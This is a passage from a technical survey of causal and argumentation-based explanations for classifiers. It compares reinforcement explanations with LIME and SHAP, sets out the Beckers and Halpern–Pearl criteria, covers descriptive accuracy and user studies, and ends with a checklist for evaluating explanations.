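Albini and colleagues see an advantage in their method giving one explanation per case, while a user could face hundreds of minimal sufficient explanations. This is a fair point for the votes classifier, but much less so for the other two. The single explanation is also long, including about 12 of the 16 votes on average, compared with about seven in a minimal sufficient explanation.

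The second row of the table also applies to reinforcement explanations. Because the votes are binary and the classifier has no intermediate variables, a reinforcement explanation of the predicted *party* would have an arrow exactly where there is a critical influence. It would be empty for 375 of the 435 politicians (86%). To explain most cases, a builder therefore has to draw the arrows to the probability or look for changes to several votes at once.

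To test whether potential influences help users find such joint changes, Albini and colleagues simulated a search. At each step, the program changed a critical influencer if there was one. Otherwise it changed the potential influencer that left the fewest potential influences in the next explanation. The baseline changed a random influencer. The guided search needed 4.7 changes on average to switch the predicted party, against 9.5 for the baseline. For parole, the averages were 2.1 and 3.0.

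The baseline is easy to beat, because random changes include votes that already count against the predicted party, and changing those makes the prediction more secure. A better comparison would be to change the votes in order of weight, starting with the greatest. In a naive classifier with two classes and binary features, this method always takes the fewest changes, so it would need at most 4.7.

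In one example, the classifier predicts that a politician is a Republican, and none of his votes is critical. Changing his vote on the budget resolution leaves the prediction the same but makes his vote on a freeze of physicians' fees critical. Changing that vote too switches the prediction to Democrat. The original prediction has 115 minimal sufficient explanations, which contain eight votes on average.

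In the Child example, the abnormal state of the lung tissue is critical to the diagnosis of lung disease, and grunting is critical to the state of the lung tissue. A list of scores for the seven observations would leave out this intermediate step.

In the parole case, the classifier predicts that a white woman will not violate parole. Both her race and her sex are critical, meaning that changing either one alone would reverse the prediction. Albini and colleagues conclude that their method can alert an expert to bias, and add that minimal sufficient explanations don't highlight it. That second claim is too strong, because a critical value belongs to every minimal sufficient explanation, and so "white" and "female" would appear in each of them. With more than two values per feature, though, other values can also appear in all of them without being critical.

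Critical influences are also an unreliable way for an auditor to find such bias. In a naive classifier, being white instead of not white shifts the odds by the same factor for every prisoner, but this influence is critical only for prisoners close enough to the threshold. In 547 of the 675 cases no influence is critical, even though race shifts the odds just as much in those cases.

### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

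Rago and colleagues extended this work with the monotonic kit, whose labels hold for every alternative value, and the stochastic kit, whose labels hold only on average. They compared both kits with LIME and SHAP on six naive classifiers and three *chain classifiers*, which are series of naive classifiers in which each one passes its predicted value to later ones. For the comparison, they turned positive LIME and SHAP scores into supports and negative scores into attacks.

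The table gives the share of influences that the monotonic kit labeled and how often the stochastic kit gave an input the same label as LIME or SHAP. The last three rows are the chain classifiers, whose accuracy is an average over several outputs.

| Dataset | Records | Inputs | Accuracy | Labelled by monotonic kit | Stochastic kit agrees with LIME | Stochastic kit agrees with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
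| Shuttle | 278 | 6 | 95.7% | 83.6% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Votes | 435 | 16 | 90.8% | 100% | 99.1% | 78.8% |
| Parole | 675 | 8 | 88.8% | 65.9% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| German | 750 | 20 | 76.4% | 51.6% | 83.6% | 73.5% |
| COMPAS | 6,951 | 12 | 70.5% | 65.7% | 98.3% | 54.1% |
| Car | 1,728 | 6 | 86.6% | 60.4% | 94.7% | 97.1% |
| Emotions | 593 | 72 | 80.2% | 15.7% | 65.0% | 51.9% |
| Child | 1,080 | 7 | 80.6% | 80.5% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
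| Asia | 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

On the naive classifiers, the stochastic kit agrees on average with LIME on 94% of labels and with SHAP on 83%. Few of the disagreements with SHAP are opposite labels. On the voting records, the stochastic kit labels every vote, while SHAP assigns neither a support nor an attack to 19.5% of them. These missing labels account for nearly all of the 21.2% disagreement. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, they account for 45.3 of the 45.9 percentage points of disagreement.

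Agreement is low on Child and Asia for a different reason. LIME and SHAP connect each input directly to the output, while the kits draw arrows to and from intermediate variables. On Child, 64% of the influences run between two classifications. Any direct arrow missing from the kits counts as a disagreement, so 9.2% agreement doesn't mean that one of the methods is usually wrong.

But leaving out the intermediate variables can cause errors. In the rain example of Rago and colleagues, the classifier first predicts rain, then uses that prediction with the wind and temperature to predict whether someone will play outside. LIME gives wind a negative score for rain, although the classifier doesn't use wind to predict rain. An explanation built from the influences can't contain an arrow from wind to rain.

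Even the correct arrows can mislead in a chain classifier. When the pressure is low, the classifier predicts rain at every temperature, although a medium temperature stochastically attacks rain. The classifier passes only the prediction "rain" to the next stage, without its probability, so changing the temperature does not affect playing outside through rain, despite the chain of arrows. The counterfactual kit, which uses critical and potential influences, omits the arrow from temperature to rain in this case.

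Another test measured how often a label gave the wrong idea of what a change would do. On German, a dataset of credit applicants, this happened for 18.5% of the stochastic kit's labels, 20.8% of LIME's and 19.8% of SHAP's. Rago and colleagues report that the stochastic kit did significantly better than the other two on all the naive classifiers. This is not true of their own results for parole, where the rate was 13.3% for the stochastic kit and 13.2% for LIME. On Child, the stochastic kit did clearly worse than LIME, at 7.1% to 2.5%.

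These rates probably understate the problem. On the German dataset, the stochastic kit labels every influence, but the monotonic kit labels only 51.6% of them. Each of the other 48.4% must have at least one alternative value that makes no difference or works in the wrong direction. The published 18.5% is much lower, most likely because the test sampled changes instead of trying every value. A user who changes a feature at random will therefore usually get the expected effect.

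The monotonic kit never misleads in this way, but it leaves out many arrows. On the Emotions dataset, where each of the 72 inputs has nine intervals, it labels only about one influence in six.

Rago and colleagues also offer a proof that every critical influence is a monotonic support, but it holds only for targets with two values. Suppose three diseases have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and changing one yes-or-no symptom makes them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The diagnosis switches from the first disease to the second, so the symptom is critical. But the change also makes the first disease more probable, so under the monotonic kit the symptom attacks it. Child has six diseases, so its explanations could contain such a case.

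### What the arrows add to a signed list

In a naive classifier with two classes, the log-odds of the predicted class c against the other class c′ are a sum with one term per feature:

log P(c | x)/P(c′ | x) = log P(c)/P(c′) + Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | c)/P(xᵢ | c′)

Under the monotonic kit, a value supports the class exactly when its term is larger than that of any alternative value. The other features don't affect this, so a value gets the same label in every case with the same prediction. As with the additive loan scorer, the explanation is just a signed list of features drawn as a graph.

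Potential influences add nothing to the list either, at least for the votes. The monotonic kit labels 77.1% of the votes as supports, and the counterfactual kit labels the same total share as either critical (3.0%) or potential (74.1%). This is expected, because if a vote counts in favour of the predicted party, some combination of the other 15 votes is almost always close enough to the threshold for this vote to decide the outcome.

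When features have more than two values, the monotonic kit adds a guarantee that its labels hold for every alternative value. On the German dataset, LIME labels all the inputs but agrees with the monotonic kit on only 50.1% of the labels, so the other half of LIME's labels lack this guarantee.

The vocabulary of argumentation adds little to reinforcement explanations. The causal model in the 2021 paper by Rago and colleagues connects every input directly to every output, so nothing in the resulting framework attacks an attacker or defends a supporter. The explanations still guarantee the direction of an effect, but that direction can differ between cases if the classifier's features interact. The 2021 paper has no experiments and says that validation is still needed.

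The 2023 journal article by Rago and colleagues provides the missing test. According to its abstract, reinforcement explanations have the advantage over the rival approach of highlighting specific relationships between features and classes, and they do better at generating counterfactual explanations by a commonly used metric. The abstract doesn't name the rival, the metric or the datasets, and it gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the advantages are.

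The claim about counterfactuals depends heavily on how they are produced. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input with a different outcome, and one can score it on whether the outcome really changes, how many features differ or how far they have moved. An arrow gives only the direction of a change, so a further procedure has to choose the features and the distances. A feature-score method used for comparison would need such a procedure too, and a difference in results could come from the procedure instead of the labels. The fairest baseline would be a list of signed feature scores, put through the same procedure.

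### Running time and size

The monotonic and stochastic kits test one change at a time, so they need fewer than 600 predictions per case even for Emotions, the classifier with the most inputs. Finding critical influences takes equally few predictions, but finding potential ones can require trying every combination of values, of which there are 65,536 for the 16 yes-or-no votes. At 3 microseconds per prediction, the speed of the simplest classifier tested by Rago and colleagues, trying them all would take a fifth of a second.

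Rago and colleagues couldn't compute the counterfactual kit for the German dataset, which has 20 features, or for COMPAS, which has 12. This may matter little for naive classifiers with binary features, since the monotonic kit gives practically the same influences with much less computation.

The kits' speed advantage over LIME matters mainly for slower models, such as the chain classifiers. With a model that takes 3 microseconds per prediction, LIME's 5,000 predictions take only 15 milliseconds.

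These tests cover small models, none with more than 72 inputs, and in the comparison with LIME and SHAP, Rago and colleagues explained at most 250 cases per dataset. Asia has only four possible inputs, so its results provide very little evidence. The tests measure only properties of the explanations: length, agreement with other methods, stability and the effects of changes. Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023) return to probabilistic classifiers in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, aiming to make explanations match how the classifier works.

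### Neural networks with hidden layers

The input–output model treats a neural network as a single equation, but the network's hidden units can be arguments too. Potyka (2021) interprets the *multilayer perceptron*, a network in which each layer of units feeds into the next, as a weighted bipolar framework. Each unit is an argument, a positive weight is a support, a negative weight is an attack, and the unit's activation is the argument's strength. Rago and colleagues cite this work as a parallel to property inversion.

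A small lending network shows how this works. Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and let the network have one hidden unit, which we can call *ability to pay*:

ability = σ(2·job + income − 1.5)

approval = σ(4·ability − 1.5·missed payment − 2)

The constants set each argument's strength before anything supports or attacks it, which is σ(−1.5) = 0.18 for ability and σ(−2) = 0.12 for approval. If the applicant has a job and a high income, both support ability and raise it to 0.82, which in turn raises approval to 0.78. A missed payment attacks approval and lowers it to 0.44.

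The framework is the network under another description, so it gives exactly the same outputs. This is both its advantage and its main limitation. The labels come from the weights, which are the same for every applicant, so only the strengths vary between applicants. The reinforcement mould would give the same labels here, because σ always increases with its input.

The two methods differ for units that can be fully on or off. The stairwell light, which is on when exactly one switch is up, needs two hidden units. The unit *either* is 1 if at least one switch is up, and *both* is 1 if both are. The light is on if *either* is 1 and *both* is 0. Reading the weights gives the same six arrows whatever the switch positions: each switch supports *either* and *both*, *either* supports the light, and *both* attacks it. One chain from the top switch to the light therefore contains only supports, while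 another ends in an attack, and the graph doesn't show which one applies.

The reinforcement mould tests the arrows on the case at hand, and only one route from the top switch survives:

| Bottom switch | Surviving route from the top switch | Effect of raising the top switch |
|---|---|---|
| down | supports *either*, which supports the light | turns it on |
| up | supports *both*, which attacks the light | turns it off |

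Here a signed list would show that the top switch works for the light in one case and against it in the other, but only the framework shows why. This explanation depends on the hidden units having meanings that the user can understand. *Either* and *both* do because we chose them, but in a trained network someone would first have to establish what each unit represents.

Size is another obstacle. A modest network for small images, with 784 pixels, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, becomes a framework with 894 arguments and up to 79,400 arrows. One way to shrink it is to merge hidden units that behave alike. If two units always have the same activation h and feed into the output with weights a and b, their joint contribution is

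a·h + b·h = (a + b)·h

so a single unit with weight a + b can replace them without any effect on the output.

Units in a trained network are rarely identical, so merging similar ones introduces errors. Suppose two units usually have almost the same activation, but one supports the output with weight 3 and the other attacks it with weight −2.9. The merged unit is a support with weight 0.1. If the activations are 0.80 and 0.78, the pair contributes 0.14, and the merged unit, with their average activation, contributes 0.08. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, the pair contributes 1.25 and the merged unit only 0.07. The user of the smaller framework would see one weak support instead of a strong support and a strong attack, and would miss the cases in which the difference between them decides the outcome.

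Anyone who merges units should therefore report the smaller framework's *fidelity*, the share of inputs for which it gives the same class as the original network. High fidelity can still be uninformative. If the network assigns 90% of cases to one class, a framework that always returns that class has 90% fidelity but explains nothing. Two frameworks can also agree on every output but compute it differently, so it is necessary to compare the hidden activations too, for instance by measuring the average difference between each merged unit and the units it replaced.

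## Judging whether a causal explanation is good

Researchers don't agree on what makes an explanation good. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, write that it is still unclear how to evaluate methods for explaining AI systems. For causal explanations there are several well-developed standards, and the loan scorer is small enough to compare them on. Its decisions for all eight possible applicants follow one rule:

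approve = job ∧ (income ∨ ¬missed payment)

The lender approves anyone who has a job and either a high income or a clean payment record. Most examples below concern an applicant who has all three.

### What would change the decision and what secures it

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward requires an explanation to answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". It should show how the outcome would have changed if the factors it mentions had been different. Beckers starts from this account.

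Feature scores do poorly by this standard. Suppose the eight applicants are equally likely and SHAP explains the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The applicant's job scores 11/24, and her income and clean record score 2/24 each. She can't tell from these numbers that losing her job would get her rejected, or that losing only her high income would not.

Two lists answer her questions in full.

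- *Counterfactual explanations.* The smallest changes that lead to rejection are losing the job, or losing the high income and missing a payment together.
- *Sufficient explanations.* The smallest sets of facts that secure approval are a job and a high income, or a job and no missed payment.

As in the university example, a change reverses the decision only if it breaks every sufficient set, so the list of sufficient sets and the list of reversing changes can each be derived from the other. An applicant who is thinking of moving to a lower-paid job needs the sufficient sets, which show that a job and a clean record are enough for approval. Someone who wants to overturn a rejection needs the list of changes instead.

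The reinforcement explanations of her case show few of these facts:

| Fact | Arrows to the decision | Arrows to the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the job leads to rejection | shown | only that it makes approval less likely |
| Losing the income and missing a payment leads to rejection | not shown | only that each makes approval less likely |
| A job and a high income secure approval | not shown | not shown |
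| A job and no missed payment secure approval | not shown | not shown |

The decision version therefore meets Woodward's standard only for single changes. A builder who has tried every combination of changes could print both lists beneath the diagram.

### Explanations that guide action

Beckers adds to Woodward's requirements that an explanation must name the variables that nobody may interfere with for it to hold. In his example, a bank requires income plus five times savings to exceed 225,000. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 (the deposit plus 30% of her income), so her total is 250,000. If the bank tells her that her income and deposit are enough, she may decide she doesn't need all her savings and spend 20,000. Her total then falls to 150,000 and the bank turns her down.

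Beckers distinguishes three senses in which setting some variables X to the values x can be enough for an outcome.

- *Weak sufficiency:* the outcome follows for every input, as long as nobody intervenes on anything else.
- *Direct sufficiency:* the outcome follows whatever values all the other variables take.
- *Strong sufficiency along N:* X = x determines the values of a set of variables N, which includes the outcome, whatever values the variables outside X and N take.

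The variables in N carry the effect from X to the outcome, so users must not intervene on them, even to hold them fixed. The bank should have told the applicant that her income and deposit are enough *as long as she leaves her savings alone*.

For Beckers, a sufficient explanation is a pair of X = x and N. It is a good one if it is true of the case and no other true one gets by with fewer of the same variables. In the real-world model of the loan scorer, where income = job, the approved applicant has three good sufficient explanations:

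| What she has | What she must leave alone |
|---|---|
| a job and a high income | nothing |
| a job and no missed payment | nothing |
| a job | the link from her job to her income |

The last row does not exist in the input–output model, where a job alone never secures approval. Beckers proves that the three senses of sufficiency are equivalent when no input causes another. The exogenous variables can then give the remaining inputs any values, so a result that holds for every setting of the exogenous variables also holds for all values of those inputs.

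A counterfactual explanation also depends on which variables are held fixed. If an applicant to Beckers's bank has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, she needs an income of just over 100,000 to get the loan if her savings stay fixed, but just over 85,000 if they grow with her income. In Beckers's definition, a counterfactual explanation states that X had the value x *rather than* x′. It also specifies which variables W to hold at their actual values and which variables N not to intervene on. X = x and W must be sufficient for the actual outcome along N, and X = x′ and W must be sufficient for a different outcome along N. In the real-world model, the loan applicant with no job, a low income and a missed payment has such an explanation. The lender rejected him because he has no job rather than a job, provided that his income would follow from the job.

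Sometimes the only counterfactual explanations involve too many changes to be useful, and a sufficient explanation doesn't show what difference another action would make. Beckers places actual causes between the two. X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause if X = x is part of a good sufficient explanation and replacing x with x′ would not give a sufficient explanation that is at least as good. Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. Her income is enough to secure the loan by itself. It makes no but-for difference, because her savings count five times, and the resulting 625,000 is also enough. But an income of 200,000 would not be enough by itself, so her income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause. This matters if she wants to change jobs and spend her savings.

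The comparison with other values also prevents bad advice, such as lighting a fire to protect a building. Suppose a short circuit starts a fire, the fire sets off the sprinklers, and the sprinklers save the building. The fire is a good sufficient explanation of the building's survival, provided that nobody tampers with the sprinklers. But the absence of a fire would be a better explanation because it doesn't depend on the sprinklers, so the fire is not an actual cause of the building's survival.

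By Beckers's definition, all three features of the approved loan applicant are actual causes, but the decision diagram shows only the job. Each feature belongs to a smallest sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if the feature took its other value.

Beckers also applies actual causes to fairness. Billy rejects every religious candidate for a post and Cindy rejects every candidate who is not religious, so nobody gets hired. A religious candidate would be rejected even without being religious, so religion is not a but-for cause of the rejection, but it is an actual cause through Billy. A reinforcement explanation captures this well, because religion supports Billy's rejection, which attacks being hired. An auditor could use this chain to find where the discrimination happens, but it would mislead a candidate who wanted to know whether giving up religion would help.

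One can act on an explanation to test whether it guides action. Maldonado and colleagues do this with their pouring robot. They rerun trials in which it spilled, using the values their causal analysis recommends, and measure how often it pours successfully.

### What the listener already knows

Unlike the accounts so far, the second part of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* makes the quality of an explanation depend on who asked for it. It represents a person's knowledge as the set K of inputs the person considers possible. If the person knows the causal model, X = x explains an outcome relative to K when four conditions hold.

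1. The outcome occurs for every input in K, so the person already accepts that it happened.
2. For every input in K where X = x holds, X = x is a cause of the outcome, though it may include superfluous parts.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.
4. X = x is false for some inputs in K and true for others, so it is news to the person but not something they have ruled out.

Suppose an auditor knows the lender's rule and that the lender approved an application, but has not seen the form. Three kinds of applicant could have been approved, and all of them have a job. "She has a job" fails the last condition because the auditor can work it out. "She has a high income" and "she has no missed payment" both pass all four conditions. So having a job does not explain the approval to this auditor, even though it has the only arrow in the decision diagram. (Halpern and Pearl use an older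 version of their definition of cause here.)

The applicant, by contrast, knows what she wrote on the form but not how the lender uses it. Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include part of the causal model for people in her position. Their example, from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, is a Mr Johansson who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. A listener may need to be told that he worked with asbestos or that asbestos causes lung cancer, depending on which they already know. A reinforcement explanation suits the applicant because its arrows supply the part of the model she is missing, but it would add nothing for someone who already knew both the rule and the form.

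An explanation can also nearly meet the conditions. If Victoria comes back from the Canary Islands with a tan, we usually accept the holiday as the explanation, although it may have rained there and she may have used a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call such an explanation a *partial explanation*. Its goodness is the probability that the conditions are met given that she went. If the chance of sun, given her tan and her trip, is 0.9, the goodness is 0.9.

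Gärdenfors measures *explanatory power* by how probable an explanation makes the outcome before anyone has observed that outcome. If all eight loan applicants are equally likely, the chance of approval is 3/8. Learning that the applicant has a job raises it to 3/4, while learning about a high income or a clean record raises it only to 1/2. The job has the most explanatory power but is still useless to the auditor, so a builder can't judge how good an explanation is by its explanatory power alone.

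Tim Miller reached a similar conclusion about the listener from research on how people explain things to one another. His review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), finds that explanations are social, meaning that people fit them to what they think the other person believes. They are also selective, because people rarely want a complete list of causes. Above all, they are contrastive. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), people ask "Why P rather than Q?" even when they don't state Q, which is called the foil.

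*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton's *Difference Condition*. If our applicant asks why the lender approved her and not a friend, a good answer under this condition cites what differs between the two cases.

| The friend has | The difference |
|---|---|
| no job, a high income, no missed payment | she has a job |
| a job, a low income, a missed payment | she has a high income and no missed payment |

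The answers correspond to her two counterfactual explanations, and which one she needs depends on the foil. The decision diagram gives only the answer about the first friend. If she asks why the lender approved her rather than rejecting her, both answers are correct, and choosing between them requires another criterion. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which identify a minimal change of input that leads to another outcome. This distinction blurs in a classifier with only two classes, such as the lender's. If the lender could also refer applicants to a human, "why not referred?" and "why not rejected?" would need different answers.

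*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories could handle contrast anyway. This dispute matters little to a builder, because an applicant with a particular foil in mind needs an answer about that foil even if some explanations have none.

Selection is a more practical problem, because it conflicts with what Beckers asks for. "You were approved because you have a job" is short and true, but it omits the danger of losing the income and missing a payment. One solution is to give the short answer first and let the user ask for more. In *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021), a recommender system offers an argument for an item and the user can request further arguments. A loan applicant could likewise open the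 arrow from her job to see the two sufficient sets behind it.

### Descriptive accuracy

An explanation can suit the listener and still be false about the system. Albini and colleagues describe a patient who is told that a medical system considers them at high risk of a disease, partly because of a high value in a blood test. The patient changes their lifestyle to lower the value, but this can't change the prediction, which would have been the same with a low value. A patient who finds this out may stop trusting a system whose diagnoses are correct, while one who doesn't will go on trusting a misleading explanation.

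Such an explanation violates descriptive accuracy, the requirement that an explanation correspond to how the system really works. Albini and colleagues (2023) define three forms of descriptive accuracy for probabilistic classifiers.

- *Naive:* for every feature in the explanation, at least one alternative value would change the probability of the predicted class.
- *Structural:* every arrow in the explanation is also a direct link in the classifier.
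- *Dialectical:* for every positive reason, all alternative values would make the target's present value less probable, and for every negative reason, all of them would make it more probable.

Each test changes one variable at a time. The dialectical form implies the naive one.

A reinforcement explanation of the probability always has naive accuracy, because the mould requires that some value of the source change the target. It has structural accuracy if its causal model has the same links as the classifier. If the classifier has intermediate stages, an explanation based on an input–output model lacks structural accuracy, because the model's arrows skip those stages.

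The mould does not guarantee dialectical accuracy. If a feature has a middle value, and raising it would increase the probability while lowering it would decrease the probability, the mould labels the feature a support. But because the current value is neither the best nor the worst, it is neither a positive nor a negative reason in the dialectical sense. An evaluator also has to translate attacks and supports into positive and negative reasons before applying the test, because an attack from missed payments becomes a positive reason for an applicant who has none.

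SHAP and LIME can fail all three forms. In an example from Albini and colleagues, a small classifier predicts a "problematic external event" from four financial signals. SHAP gives a currency devaluation a score of +0.03, even though the probability would still be 0.60 without it. The score comes from other cases, such as an unhealthy housing market without negative news, where the devaluation would change the prediction.

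Albini and colleagues measured how often this happens in seven classifiers, using 100 samples for each. The figures are the percentages of reasons that violate each form.

| Dataset | SHAP: naive | SHAP: structural | SHAP: dialectical | LIME: naive | LIME: structural | LIME: dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0 | 0 | 16.4 | 0 | 0 | 17.1 |
| German | 0 | 0 | 54.6 | 0 | 0 | 49.6 |
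| California | 0 | 0 | 16.8 | 0 | 0 | 16.8 |
| Insurance | 0 | 67.1 | 78.8 | 59.6 | 89.3 | 93.1 |
| Child | 0 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 63.7 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| HELOC | 51.8 | 100 | 94.4 | 62.2 | 100 | 97.9 |
| LC | 16.2 | 100 | 94.5 | 73.0 | 100 | 98.6 |

The last four classifiers have intermediate stages, which SHAP and LIME ignore. When Albini and colleagues applied SHAP separately to each stage, the structural violations disappeared, but between 21% and 78% of the reasons still violated the dialectical form. Their own method has no violations because it draws an arrow only where the structural and dialectical tests succeed, so its perfect score is not evidence that its explanations are more useful.

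The dialectical violation rates also make the explanations look worse than they are, because a single alternative value with no effect is enough for a violation. On the German credit data, 54.6% of SHAP's reasons violate the dialectical form, but in the earlier comparison by Rago and colleagues, only 19.8% of SHAP's labels misrepresented the effect of a change. The 54.6% figure matters when the user may choose any value, and the 19.8% figure when the user makes a typical change.

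Naive accuracy can also be too strict. It rules out any mention of income in explaining the loan scorer's decision to approve the applicant, because losing her income alone wouldn't change that decision. But if she lost her income and also missed a payment, the scorer would reject her. The small SHAP score for her income reflects this risk but doesn't show what the risk is.

### Why agreement with SHAP does not establish fidelity

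Developers of a new method often treat agreement with SHAP scores as a sign that the method is faithful to the system. This is weak evidence, even apart from SHAP's own violations.

SHAP gives the lamp circuit the same scores with and without a relay, so agreement with SHAP can't show that an explanation has the intermediate steps right. SHAP also averages over cases other than the one being explained. Its scores depend on the type of average too. The loan applicant's job scores 1.00 with marginal averages and 0.75 with conditional ones, so a method can't match both.

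Agreement can also come from the data alone, as it did for Salgado and colleagues, whose pipeline used no classifier.

A common argument for using SHAP as a yardstick is that it is the only method of its kind that satisfies three mathematical properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Albini and colleagues point out that none of these properties concerns the classifier's inner workings. Other yardsticks also have problems. They cite a comparison of six measures of faithfulness for language classifiers, in which the most faithful method by one measure could be the worst by another.

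It is better to test an explanation against the system itself. One measure, *counterfactual fidelity error*, is the difference between the change given by an explanation and the change actually needed. The first applicant in Beckers's bank example, who has an income of 75,000, needs to earn about 10,000 more. An explanation that holds her savings fixed gives an increase of 25,000, so its error is about 15,000. SHAP would not reveal this error, because its scores are not amounts by which to change a feature.

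### What people can do with an explanation

People may like an explanation without understanding the system any better, so a study has to measure both. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, using a program that had learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II by trial and error. They drew a causal graph of nine variables by hand, labelled its arrows with the program's actions, and derived the equations from recorded play. Before showing the model to anyone, they checked whether it could predict the program's next action, and it was right 94.7% of the time. For a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the same kind of model was right only 57% of the time, which is too inaccurate to base explanations on.

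The explanations include only the beginning and end of each causal chain. If a user asks why the program did not build barracks, the answer is that supply depots were more desirable, because the program had too few of them and its goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This answer is contrastive and selective in Miller's sense.

The study had 120 participants in four groups of 30. They watched five short clips of the game and, except in the group without explanations, could ask why the program did or did not take an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the program would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

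| Explanation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| none | 8.53 |
| variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| causal, with a more detailed graph | 10.20 |
| causal | 10.90 |

Participants who saw the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034), getting about one more prediction right out of eight. Those who saw the detailed causal explanations, which had a fuller graph, did not differ significantly from any other group.

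On five-point scales, participants rated the simpler causal explanations as significantly more complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying than the list of variables. Their predictions were also better, but they did not report understanding the program significantly better (p = 0.316) or trusting it significantly more. A study that asked only about understanding would have missed the improvement, and in another study participants could report better understanding without predicting any better.

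The experiment doesn't isolate what helped, because the causal explanations also mentioned the program's goals and contrasted its action with an alternative, while the list of variables did neither. The explanations combined causal and counterfactual information, so the result doesn't show whether people need one, the other or both.

Later studies vary the task. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants explained new StarCraft II behaviour in their own words, producing 240 explanations to analyse. The study design in *CausalXRL* (2026) has a more demanding control group, which can look back at earlier states of a game while the other group sees causal models. This comparison matters because reading an explanation should help more than spending the same time on past cases. One question has eight possible answers, so guessing rarely succeeds.

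Albini and colleagues tested attack and support arrows more directly. They recruited 72 people online and kept the 40 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw six diagrams from the Shuttle classifier, which recommends automatic or manual control for a landing. Participants predicted how the probability of the recommendation would change if the diagram gained another positive or negative reason. Most answers went in the expected direction, far more than chance would predict (p well below 0.001). This shows that people read a green arrow with a plus sign as raising the probability. The study didn't test whether dialectically accurate explanations help people more than others, because nobody saw an inaccurate one.

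For reinforcement explanations, a useful experiment would give one group the arrows, another the smallest counterfactual changes, and a third some past applications with their decisions. All three groups would then predict the lender's decision on new applications. The application with a job, a low income and a missed payment would be the most revealing, because someone who had seen only the approved applicant's decision diagram, with its single arrow from the job, would probably wrongly predict approval.

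### An ordered checklist

These tests run from the most basic, which takes the least work, to the one that takes the most. If an explanation fails one test, its builder should fix it before anyone tries the next, since good results in a user study don't make false arrows true.

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question, the causal model and what the output variable means. | Two careful readers expect different results from the same action. |
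| 2. Intervene on the causal model and on the system it represents, and compare. | The model predicts a different result from the one that occurs. |
| 3. Compare the arrows with the links in the system. | An arrow skips a stage or joins variables that have no direct link. |
| 4. Try every alternative value of each source, or a published grid of values. | No value has an effect, or one has an effect opposite to the label. |
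| 5. Try joint changes and follow each chain from input to output. | Two harmless changes reverse the outcome together, or a chain suggests an effect that doesn't occur. |
| 6. List what the user must hold fixed and what they must leave alone. | A user follows the advice exactly and gets another outcome because a further variable changed. |
| 7. Compare the content with what this user knows and with the foil they have in mind. | The user knew it all already, or it applies equally to the foil. |
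| 8. Have users predict the system's output on new cases, with a control group that studies past cases instead. | Satisfaction rises but predictions do not improve. |
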